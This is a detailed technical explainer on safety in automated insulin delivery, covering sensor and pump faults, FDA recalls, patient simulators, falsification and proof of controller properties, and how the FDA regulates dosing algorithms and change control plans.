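| Low-glucose alarm | Prompts the user to eat | Stays silent |
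| Fixed ceiling on insulin on board | Has no effect | Limits the overdose |
| Fingerstick | Reveals the error | Reveals the error |

In the first case, the algorithm and the suspend rule agree, but this doesn't confirm that either is right, because both rely on the same wrong sensor reading. In the second, the false reading prevents the suspend rule from acting when it would be most useful. The fixed ceiling and the fingerstick help because neither relies on the sensor.

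Engineers recognized this weakness early. Dassau, Harvey and colleagues, in *Design and Control of the Artifical Pancreas*, explain that redundant sensors were not available, so the safety system had to use the controller's sensor. Their design ran a separate hypoglycemia predictor in parallel with the controller:

1. The predictor corrects for sudden shifts in the readings, such as those after a calibration, and filters out noise.
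2. It fills gaps of up to 20 minutes by extending the trend in a straight line.
3. It calculates how fast glucose is changing and whether it will cross the low threshold within 15 minutes.
4. If so, it sounds an alarm, advises the user to eat about 16 grams of carbohydrate and sends a text message to the user or physician.

The predictor is more conservative than the controller and uses a different method, so it can catch the controller's bad decisions. It can also catch some sensor faults, because it treats a change of more than 4 mg/dL a minute as too fast to be real. But a sensor that has read 40% too low since the user put it on produces no sudden change, so the filtered readings would look plausible and the alarm would prompt the user to eat when glucose was already high.

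Wearing two sensors would help with random errors and with pressure on one of them during sleep. It would help less with a manufacturing fault, because two sensors from the same box could both be defective. A different kind of measurement gives better protection, which is a good reason for the occasional fingerstick, even though compulsory ones caused trouble for users of the 670G. A ketone sensor would also help with falsely low readings.

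Missing readings have led to recalls as well. A recall of iLet software began in March 2026 because delayed readings from a Dexcom G7 sensor could make the pump switch to dosing without sensor data. It then gave only basal insulin and the meal doses the user requested. It made no corrections for high glucose and did not reduce or suspend insulin for low glucose unless the user entered a fingerstick result. The fallback may have worked as designed, but the sensor fault made the pump use it when it shouldn't have been necessary. Similarly, the FDA lists "Unexpected Open Loop" among four problems in a 2022 recall of the t:slim X2.

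### Pumps and tubing that deliver the wrong amount

A pump may deliver a different amount of insulin than its safety layer approved. In February 2026, Medtronic warned users that the pump's height relative to the infusion site could cause this. A pump above the site can deliver too much insulin because gravity raises the pressure in the tubing, and a pump below it can deliver too little. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MiniMed 770G System* (2026), the problem affects all MiniMed pumps in the Paradigm, 600 and 700 series. The 770G alone accounts for 95,704 devices.

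The remedy is a new warning not to place the pump more than 14 inches (35.5 cm) above the infusion site. A column of water that high exerts about 3.5 kilopascals (26 mmHg) of pressure. The FDA lists device design as the cause, so a software update is unlikely to remove the problem, and users have to prevent it themselves. That may be difficult for a parent who picks up a child's pump to adjust it, a situation described in the notice.

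The software counts only the insulin it ordered, so a ceiling might allow another dose on top of insulin that has already flowed in by accident. The suspend rule could still respond once the sensor shows glucose falling, but by then the extra insulin is under the skin.

Pumps in the Paradigm series were already on sale in 2009, and the ASPIRE In-Home trial used them. Either the effect is usually small in everyday wear, or it is hard to distinguish from the other reasons glucose varies, or both.

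Two recalls of Insulet's Pods in 2026 involved torn cannulas. In March, Insulet recalled 49 lots of Omnipod 5 Pods in which a tear inside the device let insulin leak into the Pod instead of reaching the user. Fierce Biotech's *Insulet recalls certain Omnipod 5 pumps over insulin leak risks* reports 18 serious cases, including ketoacidosis, and no deaths. The defective Pods made up about 1.5% of Insulet's annual production.

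In late May, Insulet recalled more Pods, this time because of a small tear just above the skin. By May 20, Insulet had reported 24 serious injuries and no deaths, according to FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall*. This recall also covered Insulet's older DASH and Eros systems, which don't adjust insulin automatically. In both recalls, the remedy was to replace any Pod from the listed lots.

Omnipod 5 has an alert that may sound during such a leak, called Automated Delivery Restriction, but it does not detect the leak itself. The sequence is roughly as follows:

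1. Insulin leaks out, and the user's glucose rises.
2. The algorithm responds by ordering larger doses, some of which also leak.
3. Glucose stays high until the system reaches the maximum automatic delivery its limits allow.
4. The alert tells the user to check glucose and look for a problem.

So the system warns users only after it has failed to lower glucose for some time. A small leak may never push the algorithm to its maximum, and the alert doesn't apply in manual mode. The FDA warns users not to rely only on Pod alerts, because a leak can happen without triggering any. Users may feel wetness or smell insulin, but both are easy to miss. In the March recall, leaking insulin could also short-circuit the Pod's electronics, which stopped delivery completely and set off a hazard alarm. A large leak could therefore be easier to notice than a small one.

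Adaptation could prolong the error after the user replaces the Pod. Suppose someone needs 40 units a day and a third of each dose leaks out, so the algorithm raises delivery to 60 units to compensate. If the newest Pod counts for 30% of the average, as in the earlier example of an infection, the system's estimate of daily insulin rises to 46 units. The next Pod works properly but starts with an adaptive basal rate 15% too high, which the algorithm should correct as glucose falls.

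### The limits of recall data

None of these recalls supports a reliable estimate of how often a fault harms someone. The 1,248 serious injuries in the Mobi recall are alarming, but the rate depends on how many people used the pump and for how long. It would be 2.5 per 100 patient-years if total use were 50,000 patient-years, and 0.6 if it were 200,000. Even the number of devices can be ambiguous. The Omnipod 5 iPhone app had 122,823 downloads but about 80,000 active users.

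Counts of harm also depend on definitions and sources. For the t:connect battery fault, Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries* reports 224 injuries, whereas Drug Delivery Business reports 107 confirmed adverse events, two of which led to hospitalization. For the t:slim X2 speaker fault, ACP lists 700 adverse events alongside the 59 injuries, because a confirmed high glucose level alone could count as an adverse event. Comparing the totals of two recalls can therefore mislead, even when both concern the same company.

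A report of harm doesn't prove that the fault caused it. Pump users develop high glucose for many reasons, including missed boluses and real blockages. Someone who has just received a recall letter may blame the pump for an episode they would otherwise have forgotten. Other users never report anything. The FDA can also revise its statement of a fault's cause until it closes the recall.

Faults that people can recognize are also more likely to lead to recalls. A dead pump is obvious, and its owner will probably call the manufacturer. An algorithm that gives slightly too much insulin after some dinners causes lows that look like ordinary diabetes. The small number of recalls for dosing errors may therefore mean that the algorithms are reliable, that their errors are hard to notice, or both. Occasional errors by a learned policy could be just as hard to notice.

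The successes of safety layers are even harder to count, because when a suspend rule prevents a severe low or a ceiling blocks an excessive dose, there is nothing to report. The injuries from false stops are a good reason to redesign fail-stop checks, but they can't show whether those checks do more harm than good. To determine that, manufacturers would have to publish how often each check stops a pump and how often the stop was justified.

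## Testing and proving safety against models of the patient

Recalls usually reveal a fault only after patients have encountered it. Engineers can look for faults earlier by using a computer model of a patient. They can also run experiments that would be unethical in people, such as feeding a controller false readings all night or switching off its safety layer. These models provide three kinds of evidence, which differ greatly in strength.

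| Method | What engineers do | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of chosen cases | Run the controller on patients, meals and errors picked in advance | The controller coped with those cases |
| Falsification | Have a program search for inputs that break a stated property | The search found no violation, though one may exist |
| Proof | Show mathematically that no input within stated bounds can break the property | The model contains no violation, if the assumptions hold |

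*Advanced Hybrid Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) is a recent example of simulating chosen cases. The researchers tested a predictive controller on virtual patients, then repeated the test with persistent errors. Mean time in range was 92.0% in the benchmark test, 87.7% when the basal setting was too low and 87.0% when the virtual users underestimated their carbohydrates. Nearly all the remaining time was above 180 mg/dL. These are sensible errors to test, but the simulations would not reveal a dangerous combination that nobody thought to include.

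### The UVA/Padova simulator

The best-known patient model is the UVA/Padova simulator, which researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova developed. It treats the body as a set of linked compartments, each holding some glucose or insulin that flows into the next. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, set out the equations. Food passes through two stomach compartments and one for the gut. Glucose has one compartment for the blood and fast-exchanging tissues, and another for slower tissues such as muscle. In words, the equation for the first is:

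change in blood glucose = release by the liver + absorption from food − use by the brain and red blood cells − loss in urine − net flow into slower tissues

Insulin travels from under the skin into the blood and liver. After a delay, it reduces the liver's release of glucose and increases uptake in the slower tissues. Separate models simulate the errors of particular glucose sensors and the stepwise delivery of particular pumps.

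A virtual patient is one set of values for the model's parameters, such as how strongly insulin acts on the liver. The 2008 version had 26 free parameters and came with 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. Their insulin needs ranged from about 18 to 142 units a day. Good data supported the model's structure. Researchers gave labeled glucose to 244 people with and without diabetes, which let them measure the flows of glucose as well as its level (Cobelli, 2022, *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*).

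In January 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop algorithms, and in April it allowed a human trial of one based on simulation alone. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues argue in *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (2009) that a large virtual population reflects the differences between people better than a small animal trial, allows harsher tests and takes a fraction of the time. They had also checked that the simulator reproduced the spread of correction factors among real patients, glucose traces from children in a monitoring study, and moderate lows that researchers had induced in adults.

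An independent center ran one research consortium's virtual trials on its own copy of the simulator, which made it harder for developers to report only favorable cases. But according to Cobelli's figures, the center received 140 versions of algorithms from about 16 projects. A team that revises its algorithm eight or nine times against the same virtual patients may end up fitting it to the simulator.

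The FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials but not for human trials, and Kovatchev and colleagues stress that good simulated performance doesn't guarantee good performance in patients. When the 2008 virtual patients were created, reliable data on how the parameters vary together existed only for adults without diabetes, so the developers kept that pattern of variation and changed some of the averages. They then adjusted the adult values again to create virtual children and adolescents.

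Dalla Man and colleagues improved the simulation of low glucose in 2013 by adding the hormone glucagon and making insulin act more strongly at low glucose levels. They warned that the FDA had accepted both versions for single-meal scenarios only. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, each simulated patient's parameters stayed constant, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. In *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (2018), Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day and the early-morning rise in glucose. These additions extended the simulator's valid use from a single meal to a day, which is still too short to cover a controller that adapts over weeks.

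Unusual patients are another weak point. The 2013 version discards virtual patients whose parameters lie too far from the average, which removes impossible patients but probably also some rare real ones. Bequette and colleagues found the simulator useful for regulatory purposes but not for fine-tuning, because the FDA had accepted it only at the population level and they were most interested in the extreme patients whose glucose their controller failed to control.

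Virtual patients also seem easier to treat than real ones. Zhou and Ren (2022), in *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems*, found that the OpenAPS algorithm kept simulated glucose in a safe region 93% of the time. People using a version of that algorithm in the CREATE trial spent 71% of the time in range. The comparison is rough because the patients and perhaps the ranges differed, but a 22-point gap is a good reason not to take simulated percentages literally. The testbed may be more valuable for injecting faults modeled on FDA recalls and adverse event reports.

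### Stating a property and searching for a violation

Falsification and proof both need a safety property exact enough for a computer to check. In 2015, Cameron, Fainekos and colleagues, in *Towards a Verified Artificial Pancreas*, tested a PID controller that runs overnight while the user doses for meals by hand. They used an earlier published version of the UVA/Padova equations, with ten changing quantities. Time starts at 7 p.m., and their first property is:

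glucose(t) ≥ 70 mg/dL for every t from 100 to 700 minutes

The property has to hold for every combination of inputs within set bounds, which include:

- a dinner of 50 to 150 grams of carbohydrate in the first hour
- a snack of up to 40 grams, three to five hours after the start
- a bolus up to 15 minutes before or after each meal
- a sensor error of −20 to +20 mg/dL, chosen separately for each reading from minute 100 onward

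One night therefore takes about 130 numbers to describe, and 125 of them are sensor errors. Even if each error could only be −20 or +20, there would be 2^125 patterns, or about 4 × 10^37. No computer can try them all, so the tool, S-Taliro, searches with the help of a score called robustness. For this property, the score is:

robustness = lowest glucose between minutes 100 and 700 − 70

A positive score is the margin of safety, and a negative one means that glucose broke the limit. The search works like this:

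1. The tool picks a scenario within the bounds.
2. It simulates the night and calculates the robustness.
3. It uses the scores so far to choose a scenario that may score lower.
4. It stops at the first negative score. If time runs out, it reports the scenario that came closest.

Suppose the lowest glucose in the first scenario is 95 mg/dL, for a score of 25. Moving the dinner bolus earlier brings the score down to 12. Adding falsely high readings around midnight makes the controller give more insulin, so glucose falls to 68 mg/dL and the score drops to −2. The engineers can now replay and study this exact sequence of events.

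### What the searches found

Cameron and colleagues checked six properties.

| Property | Result | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose never below 70 mg/dL | No violation; closest case about 75 | 53 minutes |
| Never 150 minutes in a row at or below 70 | No violation; closest case 150 minutes at or below 85 | 59 minutes |
| Never above 200 near wake-up time | No violation; closest case 180 | 58 minutes |
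| Never above 350 | Violated, with a peak of 472 | Under 5 seconds |
| Never three hours in a row at or above 240 | Violated | 3 seconds |
| No insulin from the controller at or below 90 | Violated | 90 seconds |

The bounds on the meal dose cast doubt on the reassuring results for low glucose. The paper gives a range of 0 to 0.01 units per gram of carbohydrate, so a 150-gram dinner would get at most 1.5 units, when many adults would need about 15. If that range isn't a misprint, high glucose was almost inevitable, and the search never tried oversized boluses, which appear to have caused most severe lows in the CamAPS FX data.

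A later study used a more realistic range of 0.05 to 0.2 units per gram. Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues, in *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control System*, also tested the actual control software, about 900 lines of code, instead of reconstructing the controller from publications. The software extended the predictive algorithm from the 42-night bedside trials so that it could add insulin as well as stop it. The search found violations of eight out of ten properties. In some of the simulated nights, the software did the following:

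- It restarted basal insulin while glucose was at or below 70 mg/dL, although it could have kept the pump off for longer.
- It stopped the pump for five minutes when glucose was about 400.
- It let glucose go low when the programmed basal rate, with the same meals and boluses, would have kept it above 80.

The last comparison would be hard or impossible in a clinic, because a patient cannot repeat the same night. Based on the findings, the researchers proposed requiring glucose to reach a minimum level before insulin resumes, to prevent the early restarts. The MiniMed 640G's suspend rule includes this condition.

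Sensor error seemed to be the main cause of the violations. The search could choose successive errors of −20 and +20 mg/dL, so readings could rise by 40 mg/dL in five minutes while glucose stayed level. Some of the violations may therefore never occur in practice, and the researchers could not estimate how likely each one was. Their patient model also lacked the body's hormonal defense against low glucose. But the error bounds were too narrow to include the large, lasting errors of a defective sensor.

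A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. In 750 simulations, the software never gave extra insulin when glucose was at or below 80 mg/dL, but those simulations cover a tiny share of the possible nights, and the closest case came within about 10 mg/dL of a failure. The researchers had also resorted to random sampling because a guided search worked less well on this problem.

Even guided searches regularly miss violations. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) uses test properties chosen so that a guided search finds a violation in 55–90% of runs. A single run would therefore miss the violation 10–45% of the time. Five independent runs would all miss it less than 2% of the time, but they could easily miss a rarer violation.

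### Proofs over every input

A proof has to cover all the scenarios, so many verification tools calculate with sets of values instead of single values. If glucose is between 100 and 110 mg/dL and is falling by 1 to 2 mg/dL a minute, then five minutes later it must be between 90 and 105. The tool repeats this step through the night, and if the lower end of the range never goes below 70, no scenario within the bounds can cause a low. *In Silico Functional Verification of Artificial Pancreas Control Algorithms* lists one such tool, Flow*, which builds a "flowpipe" around all possible paths.

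The set tends to grow, and in this example it widened from 10 to 15 mg/dL in a single step. After several hours, it may include glucose levels that no real combination of inputs could produce, and the proof then fails even though the controller is safe. Cameron and colleagues used falsification instead because the established tools of this kind could handle only linear models, and the response of glucose to insulin is nonlinear.

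Another approach estimates the probability that a controller is safe. *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2019) describes a program that chooses the gains of a PID controller to keep glucose between 4 and 11 mmol/L (72 and 198 mg/dL) despite random meals, using a patient model with nine changing quantities. For each controller, the method gives a 99% confidence interval for the probability of staying within these limits. This is more informative than a failed search for violations, but it depends on the assumed pattern of meals. A 99% daily probability would still allow three or four days a year with glucose outside the limits, though the violation might only be a brief high after dinner.

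Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, go further and prove that glucose never leaves the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, without meal announcements. Their proof uses the Bergman minimal model, which tracks only glucose, insulin in the blood and the delayed action of that insulin. The controller works in three stages:

1. It sets a target for insulin action according to where glucose lies in the range.
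2. It calculates the blood insulin needed to reach that target.
3. It sets the pump rate needed to reach that blood insulin, between zero and the pump's maximum.

The guarantee holds if the patient's parameters, the meals and the errors in the controller's estimates stay within known bounds and six inequalities are true. One of them deals with the fact that a pump can't remove insulin. When glucose is at 70 and the pump is off, the body's own tendency to raise glucose must be stronger than the remaining insulin:

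natural rise > remaining insulin action × glucose

With the paper's typical parameters and a resting glucose of 80 mg/dL, glucose naturally rises by 0.028 × 10, or 0.28 mg/dL a minute. One unit of insulin that lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL over four hours lowers it by about 0.21 mg/dL a minute on average. The condition would therefore fail if much more than one extra unit were still active, as is common after a meal.

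The inequalities also look hard to satisfy together. With the same parameters, they allow the target for insulin action to change by no more than about 0.0001 per minute, each minute. For a meal that adds 3 mg/dL of glucose a minute, they require the target to reach at least 3 ÷ 180, or about 0.017 per minute, when glucose is at the top of the range. Glucose would then have to take more than two and a half hours to climb from 125 to 180 mg/dL, and ordinary meals raise it faster than that. The paper doesn't list the controller settings used in its simulations, so readers can't check whether those settings met the conditions.

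On the model used in the proof, glucose stayed in range 100% of the time in 300 three-day simulations with varied patients and meals. Singh and colleagues then ran the controller on a 13-variable simulator based on the UVA/Padova equations. With three meals a day, six virtual patients spent an average of 6.6% of the time above 180 mg/dL, and three of the six exceeded 180 even without eating. None had hypoglycemia. The controller did well by clinical standards, but the guarantee of staying below 180 did not hold on this simulator.

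The missing delays probably explain much of this. In the Bergman model, insulin goes straight from the pump into the blood, and the paper's rate constants imply that a dose has its peak effect after about 19 minutes. Insulin infused under the skin takes 75 to 90 minutes to reach its peak effect. The researchers acknowledge that they still have to add this delay and the sensor's lag.

### What a proof about glucose leaves out

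A proof covers only patients who fit the model's equations and parameter bounds. Singh and colleagues varied the main parameters by 30% in their random tests and tripled insulin sensitivity in one other patient, but real insulin needs can also triple. An engineer could widen the bounds to include illness and hard exercise. The controller would then have to be safe for someone who needs very little insulin and someone who needs a lot, without knowing which one it is treating. It might have to dose too cautiously to be of much use.

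A patient who starts within the bounds a proof assumes can also move outside them later. Illness, weight change or a new medicine alters the patient's parameters, which the controller doesn't measure directly. Many models assume that all the insulin reaches the body, so a proof based on one of them doesn't apply when a cannula leaks.

Bounds on sensor error are just as important. The proof in *Glycemic Safety Tube* assumes that errors in its estimates never exceed three standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, about 0.27% of them exceed that limit, which is nearly one a day at 288 readings a day. A defective sensor can produce much larger errors for weeks.

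Replacing the equations with a neural network trained on patient data doesn't remove the problem. People usually take insulin when they eat, so a network may learn that insulin raises glucose. A controller that relied on such a model could give too little insulin when glucose was high, or give more insulin to correct a low. Engineers can check that, across a whole range of inputs, extra insulin never raises the predicted glucose. A model that passes this check can still mispredict glucose by a dangerous amount.

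Checking a property while the device runs, which engineers call runtime verification, needs no patient model because it uses the person's own readings. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) applies this to an artificial pancreas over periods of three and six hours. The method sets a minimum for the total time that a requirement holds, much as clinical targets do, because a rule that glucose must never fall below 70 would fail after one brief dip. A rule might require at least 33 of the 36 readings in three hours to be 70 or higher. It would fail at the fourth low reading or be satisfied at the 33rd good one, even if the period had not ended. However, such a monitor depends on the sensor, and it detects a failure only after the patient has had the lows.

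### Proving what the software does

A proof is more reliable when the property concerns only the software. The suspend rule "the patient gets no insulin while glucose is below 70" depends on the sensor, the pump and the insulin already under the skin. A narrower version, "the program orders no insulin when the reading is below 70 and the pump has been off for less than two hours", depends only on the program. If readings are whole numbers from 40 to 400 and a timer counts the minutes from 0 to 120, there are 361 × 121, or 43,681, combinations, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. For larger programs, verification tools use logic to cover all the cases without listing them.

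The same approach works for a ceiling on insulin on board. Engineers can prove that the software never orders a dose that would push its own estimate above the ceiling, and the proof holds whatever algorithm proposes the dose, even a neural network. The proof does not show that the estimate is right or that the ceiling is low enough for the patient.

Software proofs can also rule out programming errors such as dividing by zero. They might have caught the decimal-point faults in the Omnipod 5 apps, but only if the specification had required the dose on the screen to equal the number typed under every regional setting, and the verified code had included the part that reads the keyboard. Engineers could easily have left that part out because they saw it as a display function.

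Even a complete proof can't correct a bad specification. A verifier could have confirmed that Tandem's Mobi pump always stayed off after an occlusion alarm until the user restarted it, but that behavior is what made its false alarms dangerous.

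## How regulators approve dosing algorithms

Engineers can verify that dosing software meets its specification, but in the United States the FDA decides whether the specified behavior is safe enough for patients. Until 2019, the FDA approved each artificial pancreas as a complete system. It now also clears dosing algorithms as separate products, each with its own list of compatible sensors and pumps.

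### From whole systems to separate algorithms

US law sorts medical devices into three classes, with Class III for those that carry the highest risk. A new type of device automatically starts in Class III, whatever its actual risk. It normally needs premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show that the specific product is safe and effective.

The FDA approved the MiniMed 670G in September 2016 as a package of sensor, pump and algorithm. Later changes that affect safety or effectiveness generally need a supplement to the original application. By February 2026, the 670G's application had at least 125 supplements, judging by the numbers in an FDA document that Innolitics reproduces. Some cover the 770G and 780G, and many are probably unrelated to dosing.

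In July 2019, Tandem asked the FDA to put Control-IQ in Class II through De Novo classification, a procedure for new types of device. The FDA agreed that December. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the resulting category, which covers software that calculates drug doses from glucose readings and commands a connected pump to deliver them.

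Other manufacturers can enter this category by a shorter route called 510(k) clearance. They must show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The new product must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions about safety and effectiveness.

Products that regulators judge equivalent can have quite different algorithms. Tidepool Loop, a phone app based on the open-source Loop project, received clearance in January 2023 by comparison with Control-IQ. Control-IQ runs on the pump and gives correction boluses automatically, whereas Tidepool Loop users confirm each one.

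The clinical evidence for Tidepool Loop came from an observational study of people using the open-source version. Innolitics' *Tidepool Loop* reproduces the FDA's summary, which focuses on 175 participants whose ages and settings matched the intended use. Their time in range rose from 62% to 70% over six months. They had 23 severe lows, or 42 per 100 patient-years, about eight times the rate in the Omnipod 5 trial.

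The same people had reported 84 severe lows in the three months before they enrolled, so their rate fell by more than three-quarters. But some may have started using Loop because of a recent run of lows, and without a comparison group, the study could not show how much of the improvement came from the algorithm. The FDA also noted that most participants were white and had relatively high incomes and education, and that the study was too small to compare rates of rare harms. It cleared the app anyway and said it would order another study after launch, as it had for Omnipod 5.

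### What the controller rule requires

The regulation for these algorithms, 21 CFR 862.1356, sets conditions that every product in the category must meet. The table lists the ones that matter most for safety layers.

| Subject | What the manufacturer must provide |
|---|---|
| Clinical data | Results that represent the intended users and realistic use, plus data collection after launch if the FDA considers it necessary |
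| Human factors | A study showing that intended users can operate the device safely |
| Lost communication | Tested measures that keep therapy safe when a connection fails and when it returns |
| Out-of-bounds data | An interface that keeps the controller operating safely when it receives data outside the specified limits |
| Hazards | An analysis that traces every hazard to a control and shows that the control works in the final design |
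| Event logs | Records of commands and confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and connection changes |
| Connected devices | Readings and delivery only from sensors and pumps that meet the FDA's matching rules, unless it accepts an alternative |

The rule on lost communication requires measures that are "appropriate, as determined by FDA", and the agency makes that judgment product by product. The rule does not prescribe a particular fallback algorithm or set a time limit. A system could return to the programmed basal rate, or give less than that, as Omnipod 5 does in its limited mode.

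This flexibility is sensible because the best fallback depends on whether the algorithm runs on a phone or inside the pump. But it means outsiders can't tell from the regulation how long a pump may deliver insulin without sensor readings, or at what rate. The testing requirement is also limited. It already covered restored connections when Tandem's Control-IQ+ software misjudged glucose trends across gaps in the sensor data, a fault that tests find only if they include the right kind of gap.

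The requirement on out-of-bounds data covers obvious errors, such as a glucose reading of 5,000 mg/dL. It can't catch a reading of 250 mg/dL when the true value is 90, because 250 is a plausible reading. The sensor has to provide part of the protection against such errors.

FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets numerical limits for the sensors. In the manufacturer's clinical study:

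- When the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, blood glucose must never be above 180.
- When the sensor reads above 180, blood glucose must never be below 70.
- For sensor readings above 180, the manufacturer must show with 95% confidence that more than 99% are within 40% of the blood value.
- No more than 1% of readings may show glucose rising faster than 1 mg/dL a minute when it is actually falling faster than 2.

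A sensor would fail because of a single reading of 65 when blood glucose was 200, but it could still pass after showing 250 when the true value was 90, as long as such errors were rare enough. For someone with 80 readings a day above 180, an error rate just under 1% would allow almost one error of this size a day. Most sensors probably do much better, but the controller's designers can't assume large errors will never happen.

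The FDA also requires sensor manufacturers to control production quality and show that gaps in the data won't stop connected devices from working as intended. But a clinical study can't reveal a fault that appears later on one production line, as happened with Abbott's sensors.

### Hazards and logs

To satisfy the hazard requirement, a manufacturer might list "falsely high sensor readings overnight" as a hazard and a limit on insulin on board as the control for it. Engineers would then feed the finished system false readings and check that the limit holds. The manufacturer has to do this for every hazard it identifies.

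Manufacturers must validate each control in the final design, which makes it harder to approve a safety layer once and then change the algorithm inside it. Patek and colleagues hoped their modular design would allow this. Under the current rule, a new algorithm creates a new final design, so the manufacturer has to show that the old controls still work with it. That seems reasonable, since a suspend rule that works well with a cautious controller may act too late with an aggressive one. The FDA's system is also modular, but its modules are the sensor, controller and pump, and the safety layer is normally part of the controller.

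The rule on event logs requires the controller to record the commands it issues, but the list of required events doesn't include the dose the algorithm calculated before a limit reduced it. If the algorithm calculates 1 unit and the safety layer cuts this to 0.3, a log with only the 0.3-unit command would comply. That log would not show how often the safety layer had acted or how large the blocked doses were.

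Tidepool Loop goes further. According to Innolitics, it records all of its algorithm's calculations every five minutes.

### Suspend rules as separate products

The FDA's *Product Classification* gives algorithms that only stop and restart insulin a separate product code, QJS. Full dosing algorithms have the code QJI. Both are Class II and come under the same regulation, so suspend-only algorithms must also meet its requirements on communication, hazards and logs.

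On February 3, 2026, after a 71-day review, the FDA cleared Medtronic's suspend algorithm, Predictive Low Glucose, together with its dosing algorithm, SmartGuard. The FDA had already cleared both as separate software products. The February decision combined extensions to type 2 diabetes and two faster-acting insulins, and added a plan for future changes.

The suspend algorithm works much like the MiniMed 640G's, which also keeps each suspension between 30 minutes and two hours. According to Innolitics, the user can set the low limit between 50 and 90 mg/dL, and stopping the pump cancels any bolus in progress.

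Predictive Low Glucose works only in Manual Mode, when SmartGuard is off, so it doesn't supervise the adaptive algorithm, which separately determines when to stop insulin. It protects people who have turned the automation off or whose pump has switched out of it, provided they have enabled the suspend feature.

This is a useful precedent for separately reviewing a suspend rule, which is simple enough to review thoroughly. It isn't a precedent for clearing a safety layer that can keep any dosing algorithm within safe limits, which would require the manufacturer to show what happens when the layer and the algorithm interact.

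### Advice on closed-loop devices

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), which is not legally binding, advises manufacturers on safety layers for automatic ventilators and anesthesia machines as well as insulin systems. It recommends that they consider limits on each dose, on how quickly delivery changes and on the total delivered over time. The total should include any drug to which the body has not yet responded, so for insulin this limit amounts to a ceiling on insulin on board.

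The guidance defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when a fault stops normal operation. For example, a drug pump that loses its sensor might alert the user and continue at a predetermined rate. The FDA advises manufacturers to consider how quickly users can react and whether they have the access and training to take over. It also recommends an alert when delivery stays at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target. Omnipod 5's Automated Delivery Restriction alert works roughly this way.

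Some of the advice would have helped with problems that appeared after devices went on sale. The FDA recommends recording what users do when a device enters fallback during a clinical study, because people don't always behave as designers predict. It also warns that users of automated devices may become complacent or lose skills. Someone who had followed this advice over a long enough trial would not be surprised by the 670G's frequent exits from automated mode or the rise in missed meal doses on Control-IQ.

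The guidance offers less help with learned policies. The FDA says it does not intend to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and encourages manufacturers to discuss their designs with the agency early. It does ask them to describe the model, how they trained it, and how they divided the data between training and testing, and to explain why the patients in the data represent the people who will use the device.

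A policy that kept learning would be harder to test. The FDA suggests that manufacturers may show that a device meets its specifications across all combinations of adjustable settings. A conventional controller with three settings and ten possible values for each has 1,000 combinations, which a simulator can run easily. A neural network whose weights are fixed after training may have no more settings than that. But if 10,000 weights could change during use, even two possible values for each would give 2^10,000 combinations. The manufacturer would need another argument, such as a proof that the output stays within certain limits.

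### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

A significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new submission. Since December 2022, US law has allowed an exception called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission.

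FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies this to devices that use AI. The plan has three parts, which might look like this for a learned dosing policy:

1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer will retrain the network once a year on new patient data, with the same inputs, intended users and dose limits.
2. **Modification protocol.** It will test each new version on data from patients and clinics that played no part in the training. The new version must not increase predicted time below 54 mg/dL.
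3. **Impact assessment.** Retraining might worsen results for young children, who are rare in the data, so the manufacturer will test them separately.

The manufacturer can use the plan to release the new version only if it passes; otherwise, it would probably need a new submission. A manufacturer that departs from its plan can face legal action, including seizure of the product. FDA staff stressed in a January 2025 webinar that these plans are optional. They are available for premarket approval and De Novo classification as well as 510(k) clearance, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

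The law also makes it harder for a series of small updates to lower the standard for other products. A manufacturer that claims equivalence to a device with a plan has to compare its product with the version the FDA originally reviewed. It can use an updated version only if the FDA has reviewed that version separately.

### Which controllers have a plan

At least one cleared dosing algorithm has a predetermined change control plan. Medtronic's February 2026 clearance includes a plan for SmartGuard and Predictive Low Glucose that lets the company add compatible devices but doesn't cover changes to dosing. The plan follows FDA's 2024 draft guidance for all medical devices, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, rather than the guidance for AI.

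Tidepool Loop had a similar arrangement in January 2023, although the FDA's summary doesn't call it a change control plan. The FDA reviewed Tidepool's procedures for testing new sensors and pumps, and decided that devices added under those procedures would not need a new clearance.

Insulet used the ordinary clearance process to change the Omnipod 5 algorithm. In December 2025, after a 176-day review, the FDA cleared a new glucose target of 100 mg/dL, below the previous minimum of 110. Insulet also changed the Automated Delivery Restriction alert so that users could stay in automated mode after acknowledging it. The FDA's letter, reproduced in Innolitics' *Omnipod 5 Algorithm*, mentions no change control plan.

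The evidence for the lower target came from a simulated trial. Insulet compared simulated results at the new target with real-world results at 110 and found that the simulated results met its standard for non-inferiority. Virtual patients seem to be easier to treat than real ones, so the new target could look safer than it is. Insulet submitted details of the study in line with the FDA's guidance on the credibility of simulations, but the public summary doesn't give numerical results.

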